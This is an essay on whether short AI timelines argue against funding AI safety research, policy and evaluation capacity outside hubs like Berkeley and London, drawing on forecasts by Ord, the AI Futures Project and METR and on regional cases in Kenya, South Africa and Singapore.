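# How AI timelines bear on the value of building safety capacity outside the hubs

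## What has to be decided, and the background it needs

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including global catastrophe. It includes technical research, tests of what the systems can do, and the laws and public bodies that govern them. Most full-time AI safety workers live in or near a few cities, chiefly San Francisco and Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington DC. Building the field elsewhere takes years, and AI powerful enough to transform civilisation may be only a few years away.

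A philanthropic funder with a million pounds a year to spend could hire people in London or open a centre in Nairobi, São Paulo or Delhi. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, has advertised a London post at £84,000 to £109,000, so the million would pay for nine to eleven people there, before rent and other overheads. They could join organisations that already have managers, colleagues and contacts, and might be useful within months. Salaries would probably be lower at the new centre, but someone would first have to find a director, recruit researchers and persuade local universities and ministries to take an interest. For some years the centre would produce less than the London staff. The funder may have gained very little if transformative AI arrives during those years, but if it arrives later, the centre may by then be doing work that nobody in London is in a position to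 do.

### Where people work on AI safety now

In 2017 only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI, and by 2025 over a thousand did, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. A hub is a city or region where these people are already concentrated: the San Francisco Bay Area, London, Oxford and Washington DC. Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge have smaller clusters. Job advertisements also favour the hubs. 80,000 Hours' *Open position* notice for a careers adviser listed London, Washington or the Bay Area as the ideal base, with other places open to the right candidate.

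Shared offices do a lot to hold a hub together. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, houses several organisations and independent researchers, and runs fellowships and workshops for newcomers. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal (2026) attributes much of Constellation's promise to the number of experienced people who work there. Bergal makes grants at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

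The leading AI companies are the hubs' other attraction. Many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study state-of-the-art models, as researcher David Krueger told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. This belief is somewhat exaggerated, since some company employees report having little more access than academics do, but it still affects where people choose to live.

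Published papers give a wider picture. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a machine-learning model to pick out research articles on AI safety. ETO's *AI safety* gives these figures for English-language articles from 2019 to 2024, by the country of the authors' institutions:

| Country | Articles | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article |
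|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 37.8 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 13.0 |

India is nearly level with the United Kingdom. Among institutions, Tsinghua University in Beijing ranks second, after Carnegie Mellon. Neither Brazil nor Kenya is in the top ten.

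ETO tried to include all research related to AI safety and security, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* warns that the model sometimes includes irrelevant articles. A paper on making an image classifier robust to noise could well count, while an unpublished study inside an AI company does not. Article counts are therefore a poor guide to where people work on catastrophic risk for a living, but a better guide to where a new centre could recruit. By that measure, Delhi starts with a large pool of people in adjacent research, and Nairobi with a much smaller one. India's low citation rate is some reason for caution, though most Indian articles are recent and have had little time to gather citations.

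### Four kinds of non-hub capacity

Non-hub capacity means people, organisations and public bodies outside the hubs that can do AI safety research, evaluation, policy or oversight. These activities have very little in common, so an argument that is sound for one can fail for another.

Technical research consists largely of experiments on models, such as testing how a model represents information internally or whether its safeguards withstand a determined attack. Results can be shared freely, so in principle the work can happen anywhere with skilled people and enough computing power, but computing power is a real barrier. Anthonio Oladimeji, who works on AI safety in Nigeria, points out that most research groups in the Global South can't train a frontier model from scratch unless a major institution backs them. These groups can still do cheaper work, some of which is easier to do locally,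 such as checking whether a model's safeguards hold in Yoruba or Hausa.

Policy advice depends much more on location. The people who brief ministers, comment on draft laws and prepare diplomats for negotiations need to know the country's legal system and have the trust of its officials. An expert in Washington cannot easily do this work for the Brazilian government, however well they understand the technology.

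Government evaluation bodies test AI models. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Canada and Australia also have institutes. Private donors can train future staff for such a body or pay for the groundwork, but only a government can give it a budget, official standing, and influence when it asks companies for access to their models.

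Training programmes, which include courses, fellowships and student groups, are the quickest to start and already operate on some scale. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by Constellation and Kairos, an organisation that supports student groups, that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026. The difficulty is keeping graduates in the places where they trained. Bergal describes, for example, a physics doctoral student named Ryan who helped to run a student group at the University of Queensland. He took an introductory AI safety course, joined the pilot of a research fellowship called MATS, went to a workshop in Berkeley, and has co-led MATS since late 2022. Brisbane lost an organiser who became important to the field as a whole.

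A funder who backs a training programme in São Paulo should decide beforehand what would count as success. A graduate who leaves for London is a success if the aim is more good people in the field, wherever they end up, but a loss if the aim is an institution that Brazil can rely on. Under the first aim, the programme competes with other programmes on cost per strong recruit.

### Transformative AI, timelines and takeoff

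The deadline in the funder's problem is the arrival of transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined this as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a greater one. He also gave a more detailed version, which any one of the following would satisfy:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
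- AI that could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most of the full-time jobs of 2016 or more than half of the world's wages.
- A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of the transition itself.

None of these requires a machine with a human-like mind. Three years later, his colleague Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

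In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term for the point at which AI dramatically changes civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, AI that has left half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. One reader objected that these milestones are vague and could fall years apart. Ord agreed, but defended the definition because he wants to know the deadline by which people need to have had their impact. He argued that a more precise test, such as AI able to replace 99% of remote workers, would leave open how its date relates to that deadline.

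His answer suits a funder's purposes, but the reader's point matters more for capacity outside the hubs than for most work. An AI takeover would end everyone's chance to act at the same time, whereas mass unemployment would leave the governments of Kenya and Brazil with many decisions still to make and a greater need for competent advice than before.

AI timelines are forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, and "short timelines" means that it arrives soon. Informed people disagree by decades, so a probability distribution over different periods is more useful than a forecast of a single year. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. It could last months or many years, and a slow takeoff would give a young institution time to develop while the transformation was under way.

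Field-building is work that brings people and organisations into a field instead of doing the field's work directly. Opening a centre in Nairobi is mostly field-building, at least at first. There is fair evidence that field-building can redirect careers. In 2023 Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Of these, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team funded among the four main influences on their path. A quarter named a university group, which is encouraging for places with universities but no AI companies. But the survey went to people who had already entered the field or come close, so it cannot show how many others went through the same programmes and then did something else.

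### The disagreement

The case for concentrating safety capacity near the labs starts with timing. If a regional ecosystem needs about ten years to produce work comparable to that of an established one, and transformative AI is five years away, the capacity will arrive after the decisions it was meant to improve.

Those who hold this view often add that work has more leverage if transformative AI arrives early, meaning that a given contribution changes the outcome more. They argue that this is because fewer people are preparing for early arrival and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. The research group Forethought sets out both reasons in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) but is not convinced that they settle the matter. A commenter on Ord's essay, who gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated within five years, argues that work aimed at an early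 date will still be fairly useful if AI arrives later, whereas work aimed at a late date is worth less if AI arrives early.

Other objections to building new centres apply on any timeline. Few people could found a good centre, and doing so would take them away from other work. A new centre also struggles to attract people until it has a community around it, which is hard to build without a centre. If researchers do better work when they are close together, a centre that draws some of them away from Berkeley or London could do harm.

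The case for building safety capacity outside the hubs starts from uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive. Ord suspects that people in AI safety underrate work that takes some years to pay off well, such as founding a research field, starting an organisation or training promising students. He wants governments, universities and civil society to prepare much more for early arrival, but he thinks the existing AI safety community may have gone beyond preparing for it and begun to bet on it.

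Supporters of regional work also question the ten-year figure, because it describes an entire ecosystem and some parts could be ready sooner. A course can run within months, and an adviser whom a ministry already trusts might be useful almost at once. Much of the value may also come after transformative AI has arrived, when every country will have to regulate and live with systems that foreign companies built. Kouadio Meniansou Noel Arthur argues in a forum discussion of timelines that the date hardly matters, because the EU, the US and the UK are writing their rules now, without meaningful input from the regions most likely to be affected.

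People disagree partly because they have different projects in mind. Short AI timelines are a strong argument against a Nairobi laboratory that tries to catch up with Berkeley on frontier research, because it may not have enough time. The argument is much weaker against a five-person unit that helps the Kenyan government evaluate foreign AI systems, since the unit has no rival in Berkeley and would still be useful after transformative AI arrives.

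### Who has to choose, and what the answer depends on

Philanthropic funders face the choice most openly. Bergal's team alone gave more than $150 million in 2025 to increase the number of capable people working on catastrophic risks, mostly risks from AI. A funder of that size can pay for both options, so it has to decide how to split its money between them.

Governments face a different choice, because few would consider paying for researchers in California. If they don't build capacity at home, they must rely on what the British and American governments choose to share. The choice is most pressing for middle powers, which are countries other than the United States and China with significant economic or diplomatic weight.

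Founders risk years of their lives on one organisation and cannot divide those years among several. Bergal thinks many of the people that the larger research and policy organisations are now hiring could do more good by starting or helping to lead a field-building organisation, though this is her judgement and not the result of a rigorous comparison.

For individuals, career stage and family ties both matter. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, holds that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline. 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant* includes his contrast between a new graduate and a senior government official, who have vastly different leverage. A 45-year-old engineer with children at school in São Paulo may never move to Berkeley, in which case the alternative to AI safety work in São Paulo is some other job there.

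All of them need estimates of the same few quantities:

- **AI timelines:** the chance that transformative AI arrives in each coming period.
- **Maturation time:** the years between first funding a regional effort and its producing work comparable to that of an established one, estimated separately for research, policy advice, evaluation and training.
- **Leverage:** how much a contribution of a given size would change the outcome at each possible arrival date.
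- **Post-arrival share:** the fraction of a programme's value that remains if it matures only after transformative AI has arrived.
- **Relative output:** what the same money would achieve near the labs, allowing for the chance that another funder would have paid for those staff anyway.
- **Retention:** how many of the people a programme trains stay in the region, and what the ones who leave are worth to the field elsewhere.

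Some of these are linked. A very fast takeoff would shrink the share of almost any programme that falls after arrival, and a forecast with most of its weight on the next three years would rule out a research institute much more readily than a training course.

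## How to choose a forecast of when transformative AI arrives

A funder deciding whether to support a centre in Nairobi needs to know how likely the centre is to be doing useful work before transformative AI arrives, not the year it will arrive. To estimate this, they choose the event that sets the deadline, find a probability distribution for its date, and calculate the probability that the event happens after the centre should be ready.

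### Choosing the event

Forecasters who seem to disagree about dates are often forecasting different things. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people have in mind when they talk about timelines, including the first AI system with a particular ability, the moment when humans no longer take part in AI research, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

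The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes regular forecasts, concentrates on three abilities:

- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
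- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or top-expert AI for short, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

A company could build the first of these well before the last, because coding is only part of AI research and AI research is only a small part of what experts do. Transformative AI may come later still. Toby Ord told Wiblin (2026), in an 80,000 Hours interview on 2 July, that a superintelligent system fresh from a data centre might resemble a brilliant graduate who has never had a job. It could need anything from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the occupation. Mowshowitz expects a much shorter gap, since an automated researcher could quickly build better successors. So two people can agree that a Superhuman AI Researcher will exist in 2028 and still differ by years over when transformative AI will arrive.

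The arrival of transformative AI is a sensible default deadline for a funder, but some projects have an earlier one. A technical research laboratory in Delhi, for example, would face competition from automated researchers as soon as they existed.

### Using a distribution instead of a year

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of arrival dates, because informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range has to assume most of the others have misread the evidence. Individual forecasters are also very unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is a leading figure among those who expect AI soon, yet in March 2026 his 80% interval for top-expert AI ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, which leaves a 10% chance of arrival before about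 March 2029 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2126.

A single year leaves out nearly all of the uncertainty in a forecast. In March, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Most listeners would have taken his median, 2030, to mean "in three to five years". Ord suspects that much of the disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. On his distribution, people who say AI could transform the world within a few years are right, and so are those who say 10 to 20 years is more likely.

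Forecasters who name a year can also lose credibility if it passes uneventfully. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many media outlets reported it as a firm prediction. The team later explained in a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

Planning around a single date does even more damage. Ord divided Kokotajlo's March forecast by American presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for anything later. A planner who prepared only for the likeliest term would be wrong about two times in three. Ord also warns ministers against using the uncertainty as an excuse to assume whichever date suits them, and against waiting for it to clear up. He compares their position to a town below a volcano that may erupt within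 a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan now, and it should also start on earthworks that would take years to build.

The same figures give the chance that a project is ready before AI arrives. In the table below, the last two entries for Ord assume that he spreads probability evenly between the dates he has given.

| Project ready by | Chance it beats transformative AI (Ord) | Chance it beats top-expert AI (Kokotajlo, March 2026) |
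|---|---|---|
| Early 2029 | 90% | 72% |
| Early 2033 | about 70% | 37% |
| Early 2037 | about 55% | 24% |

A training course that starts in 2027 belongs in the first row, and a regional ecosystem that takes ten years to build belongs in the last. Even on Ord's forecast, the ecosystem's odds of being ready before transformative AI arrives are not much better than even.

### How much Ord would discount a slow project

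Ord gives the example of a book, which he reckons needs about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan, sell, write and publish it and for people to read it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline. This calculation assumes that a late book is worthless. A project that would still have some value after transformative AI arrives would lose less than 20%.

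Ord adds that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which favours work that has an immediate effect. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Taking everything into account, he guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it will remain their best option about half the time, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best and can remain the best even after its value is heavily discounted.

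A funder can't assume that guess applies to a centre in Nairobi. It is about people who already have an outstanding slow option, and it is disputed whether a regional centre is several times better than the next-best grant. But the guess does imply that needing seven years is not enough reason to reject the centre.

Ord also points out that the world would be different if transformative AI arrived late. By 2035 other companies might lead the field, China might be ahead in chips, and the United States might no longer be a close ally of Europe. He told Wiblin that building a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but could be the most important thing to do if it were ten years away. A funder who expects a long wait should be less sure that today's hubs will still be the places that matter.

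### The newest forecasts

Ord's median was still 2038 in the July interview, although he said he could not rule out arrival within nine months. Several other forecasters have since changed their forecasts substantially.

The AI Futures Project published three revisions in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for top-expert AI became about a year and a half earlier. The main reason was that the length of software tasks AI can complete had grown faster than either expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added new methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue, but their dates became only slightly earlier.

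The large change came after METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, studied Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

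*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days after the METR study, calculated that AI assistance alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August, under even the forecasters' most aggressive model, the chance of that happening by November was less than 4%. They then extended several trends to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher would appear. The date was July or September 2027 from a straight-line projection of AI's research judgement, late 2027 from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated, and mid-2028 from employees' reports of their own speed-up. All the forecasters now think one will probably arrive in 2027. Before the METR study, the earliest forecast among them was Kokotajlo's, which gave even odds of one before 2029.

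Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Croxton (2026) describes the change at the forecasting group Sentinel in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, and Mowshowitz describes the change in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's forecast. The table lists these forecasts with three older ones that Ord cites or gives himself. Metaculus is a website that pools its users' predictions. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means roughly human-level AI.

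| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-expert AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 (previously 2031) |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
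| Metaculus users | By March 2026 | AGI | About 5 years away |
| Ord | July 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, Epoch AI | By March 2026 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

The bottom three rows all predate METR's study, so Ord's unchanged median in July is no answer to it.

### Whether the new evidence justifies a narrower forecast

Forecasters' track records offer a good argument for replacing Ord's wide distribution with a narrow, early one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra underestimated progress too. In January 2026 she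 predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that a model released soon afterwards had already reached about 12 hours, up from five, though with a very wide margin of error.

Ord's appeal to expert disagreement is also weaker than it was in March. Several of the surveys and forecasts he cites date from 2022 and 2023, and some of the people in them have since changed their minds. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if acceleration continues to compound.

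However, the METR study is a narrow base for so large a change. The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the reasoning. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. In a separate episode recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) called the gap between such tasks and messy real-world work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

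Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and then had second thoughts. He makes three objections that matter here:

- METR measured progress towards automating AI research. Sceptics have always doubted the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to an AI that excels at everything, because data from other fields may be slow to collect. The study has no bearing on that step.
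- METR ruled out growth in the computing power used to train models as an explanation, but not growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers became more productive would naturally give them more of it, so some of the credit that went to AI may belong there.
- Anthropic staff reported in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company would sooner lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep the latest AI, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

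The first objection is the most important for a funder outside the hubs. The November evidence is a strong reason to put more probability on the next two or three years, especially for automated AI research. It is much weaker evidence about how soon a research breakthrough in California would transform government or employment in Kenya, so it is a poor reason to rule out later dates. The AI Futures Project's own record also counts against a narrow range, since Kokotajlo's dates moved later for a time after he first settled on 2027 and have now moved earlier again.

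A funder could act on this by mixing forecasts, as Ord suggests doing with the views of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. Giving equal weight to Ord's distribution and to the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, which is a 50% chance of top-expert AI before 2028, produces a 25% to 30% chance that the deadline falls before 2028. This mixture is rough because the two forecasts concern different events, but it would still make anything that cannot produce results in 2027 noticeably riskier to fund than Ord's figures alone suggest. It would also leave a better than 70% chance of more time. Mowshowitz draws a similar lesson from his own forecast, arguing that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

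### What a deliberate slowdown would change

The AI Futures Project bases its dates on the assumption that nobody will substantially slow AI development on purpose, but someone might. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

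A slowdown would push back the deadline without changing the project's own schedule. With a four-year delay, for example, a centre that opens in early 2033 would have the same chance of being ready in time as one that opens in early 2029 without the delay. On Kokotajlo's March figures, that raises its chance from 37% to 72%. If the funder thinks such a delay has a one-in-four chance, the overall chance of being ready in time is three-quarters of 37% plus one-quarter of 72%, or about 46%.

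This probably overstates the gain. A slowdown helps only if it begins before AI arrives, and the sooner AI arrives, the less time there is to negotiate one. The March figures may also already include some slowdown, because the AI Futures Project didn't decide until August that its forecasts would assume the fastest progress technically possible.

The kind of slowdown matters as much as its likelihood. Ord distinguishes a pause, after which development resumes automatically, from a moratorium, which lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for ending it. A one-year pause would do little for an institution that needs ten years to mature, whereas a moratorium could last the whole ten years. Ord thinks a moratorium might become easier to maintain as people got used to it and investors lost interest. But he also thinks it could go wrong if computing power accumulated while many developers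 waited just below the forbidden level, ready to race as soon as the ban ended. A centre founded during such a moratorium might have many years to prepare and then very little warning.

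## How to estimate the time a regional ecosystem needs to mature

Whether a centre in Nairobi is ready before transformative AI arrives depends as much on how quickly the centre matures as on how quickly AI advances. People often assume that a new AI safety ecosystem takes about ten years to mature. Nobody seems to have tested this by following a set of regional efforts from first grant to maturity, so a funder has to build an estimate from smaller pieces.

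### Where the ten-year figure could come from

The closest thing to a derivation of this time is a thought experiment about a local AI safety group. In *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, Leong (2022) supposed that the group needs two years to develop good programmes and two more to scale them up, and then runs them for five. Its members then take five years to become capable researchers and do five years of effective research, which makes 19 years in all. Leong wanted to show people who expect AI to arrive late how early they would have to start, and had not timed any real group.

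The 19 years run until the last members finish their research, but a funder cares more about when good research begins. On Leong's numbers, a new member takes five years to become a capable researcher. Somebody who joins at the end of year two, when the programmes have become good, is capable at the end of year seven, and somebody who joins at the end of year four, when the group has reached full size, is capable at the end of year nine. Nine years is close to the usual decade, and more than half of it is training.

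The training time is also the number most open to doubt. One commenter on the post had the impression that many leading safety researchers did strong work almost at once, or after about a year. If training takes one year instead of Leong's five, the first capable researchers appear in year three instead of year seven. Another commenter, Thomas Woodside, thought that recruiting undergraduates would achieve nothing if AGI was five years away, but that work with technology executives, policymakers and practising machine-learning researchers would follow a different timetable. Leong had allowed for this in the post, but noted that senior people have less time to engage and young people are more open to new ideas. These objections favour Delhi over Nairobi, because Delhi has far more working researchers who could switch fields.

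The growth of the whole field gives a rough check. 80,000 Hours puts it at 3,000% over eight years, or about 54% a year. At that rate, a community of five full-time people would reach 50 in between five and six years and 100 in about seven. A new region might grow more slowly, since most of the field's growth happened in the hubs, or faster, because it can borrow courses and mentors that did not exist in 2017.

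Start-up clusters have taken longer. Startup Genome, a firm that advises governments on start-up policy, has tracked more than 180 of them and finds that they usually take 15 to 20 years to mature. London, Toronto and Stockholm all took that long, and Amsterdam was slightly quicker. The firm also finds that a handful of clusters grew from about $1 billion in value to $10 billion in five to seven years, but most of the others still need 15 to 20.

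Most of that delay has no equivalent in AI safety. Start-up founders have to fail and try again, and investors have to sell one company before they can invest the money in the next. A safety community that lives on grants can skip this cycle, and it needs dozens of people rather than billions of dollars, so the start-up figures are better treated as an upper limit. The comparison does hold for culture. Startup Genome considers a city's willingness to celebrate founders, mentor them and bring them home the slowest thing to change. A student in São Paulo who wants to write a thesis on catastrophic risk from AI has a similar problem if no professor there takes the subject seriously.

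### Which steps have to wait for others

A regional ecosystem needs a funded organiser, a first cohort of trainees, junior researchers, senior mentors, independent organisations and, eventually, some influence on government. If the region has to grow everything itself, the first four must come in that order, because each depends on the one before. The region will have no local mentors until some of its first junior researchers have gained several years' experience.

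The first step can be quick if somebody brings the know-how from elsewhere. In *AI Safety Hub Free Agency*, the founder of the Lisbon AI Safety Hub proposes sending experienced organisers to cities such as Seoul and Jakarta. Each would find a local person to own the project, set it up with them, and leave after three to six months, by which time it should sustain itself. The evidence is limited to Lisbon and Singapore, where outsiders started hubs with local partners, and the founder presents the three to six months as a hypothesis. A commenter was quite sceptical because a hub depends on local knowledge and networks, and argued that more support for existing groups would give them the same advice without sending anyone.

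The proposal also sets a modest standard for success. Each new hub should run fellowships with at least ten graduates, and at least five people from its city should go on to further fellowships or AI safety jobs. A hub could meet that standard and still be years away from producing research that people in London would want to read. The estimates of a few months and a decade can therefore both be right, because they concern different stages of a hub's development.

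A first cohort takes little longer. The Nairobi-based ILINA Program, which trains young African researchers, runs a 12-week seminar. New groups can also adapt published course material instead of writing their own.

Mentors take the longest to train, but a programme can use mentors based elsewhere. In early 2026, AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month research fellowship in Cape Town with mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT, the University of Toronto and other institutions abroad, none of whom had to move to South Africa permanently. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes ten fellows working with these mentors on problems such as how groups of AI agents can cooperate safely.

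New organisations can use another organisation's administration in the same way. The Safe AI Forum, which runs international meetings of scientists on extreme AI risks, began in 2023 as a project inside FAR.AI, an established research organisation. It had become an independent non-profit by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). ILINA receives donations through an American charity.

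Work with government can start at any point, because officials may want to meet a well-informed local person long before the region has a research community. But access depends on who holds office, and an ally in a ministry may leave at the next election.

A region without outside help needs about a year to organise and teach a first cohort, one to five years to turn the best members into capable researchers, and perhaps three to five more before those researchers can supervise others, for a total of five to eleven years. A region that uses mentors from elsewhere can have capable researchers in two to six years. The ten-year figure is therefore believable for a research community that can renew itself without outside help, but too long for almost everything else.

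### How long some recent efforts took

The table gives the time from the start of each effort to later steps. Some efforts involved preparatory work before the starting date, so their true times are a little longer.

| Effort | Start | Later steps, with time from the start |
|---|---|---|
| ILINA, Kenya | First seminar and fellowship, 2022 | Graduates in established fellowships abroad: within 2 years. Policy brief for a planned African council: 3 years |
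| AI Safety South Africa | Its leaders' circle holds a first workshop, 2023 | Paper at a workshop of a leading conference: 2 years. Research fellowship with mentors from abroad: about 3 years |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Grant to its parent centre, October 2022 | Published tests with Japan: 2 years 4 months |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Launch, 2024 | Twelve research projects with funding: about 1 year |
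| Safe AI Forum | Project inside FAR.AI, 2023 | Independence: about 2 years |
| UK AI Security Institute | Money for its forerunner, April 2023 | Founding of the institute: 7 months. First published tests: 13 months |

ILINA is the closest match to the imagined centre in Nairobi. By early 2024 it had run a seminar and a fellowship for two years, and former participants had gone on to programmes such as the research fellowship at GovAI, a British institute for AI governance (ILINA Program, 2024). In May 2025 ILINA's Cecil Abungu and two co-authors published *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* with Brookings. The paper recommended a safety agenda to the planned Africa AI Council. By its fifth round ILINA was asking fellows for work that an established institute might commission. *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* includes advice for African policymakers,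 the effect of EU law on the Global South, and hands-on tests of whether people can misuse AI for manipulation or surveillance.

This is quick progress for a small programme, though much of it is in training. Sending graduates to GovAI does not give Kenya an institution that could do GovAI's work, and such an institution may take longer to build as ILINA gets better at placing people abroad.

Cape Town's progress should be read with similar caution. Benjamin Sturgeon, now a director of AI Safety South Africa, was working independently when he spoke on technical research at Effective Altruism UCT's *The First South African Workshop on AI Safety and Governance* in 2023. Leo Hyams, who founded AI Safety South Africa, was later lead author of a paper for a workshop at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences. By late 2025 the organisation had raised $117,000 from Open Philanthropy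 and $134,000 from the UK AI Security Institute, according to *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund. More than 1,000 people applied for the fellowship in early 2026.

Hyams said afterwards that the fellowship had proved Cape Town could run world-class programmes. The fellowship is good evidence that an able team there can host such a programme within about three years. But the ten fellows came from eight countries, including China, Brazil and Switzerland, and the research direction came from the Cooperative AI Foundation. How much capacity South Africa gained depends on how many of the fellows stay or come back, and on whether the next round needs as many mentors from abroad.

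Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, gives some idea of what a mature organisation outside the hubs looks like. By its own account, its chief executive spoke at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and one of its managers helped write the interim international scientific report on advanced AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists the July 2026 launch of a second version of its platform for monitoring risks from frontier models. The organisation has also begun to help other places. At Concordia AI's *AI Governance in Singapore*, an event with the city's new AI safety hub, its staff presented a study of AI safety in Singapore and shared a panel with an official from the government agency that oversees the national safety institute. If organisations outside the hubs can help their neighbours in this way, later efforts should mature faster than earlier ones.

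### How governments have built testing bodies quickly

The UK AI Security Institute is the best evidence against a fixed ten-year delay. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. The taskforce hired senior researchers from AI companies and universities, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and published its first test results the following May. Since renamed the AI Security Institute, it now also provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

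Part of this speed came from money, and much of the rest came from being in London. The institute could recruit people who already lived in a hub, so it didn't have to wait for a first cohort to gain experience. A government in Nairobi with the same £100 million would have to persuade most of its senior staff to move there, or else train them.

Singapore is a fairer test because in 2022 it was a much smaller centre for AI safety than London. Its government gave the job to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* describes a $50 million grant that began in October 2022 and a plan to train 100 researchers. US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives at the 2025 AI Action Summit* (2025) reports that the government presented the results of joint tests with Japan at the Paris summit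 in February 2025. The institute has since worked with Canada on whether AI models judge other models' answers consistently across languages, and with South Korea on whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks. These useful contributions draw on local knowledge in a multilingual Asian city, and they came within a few years.

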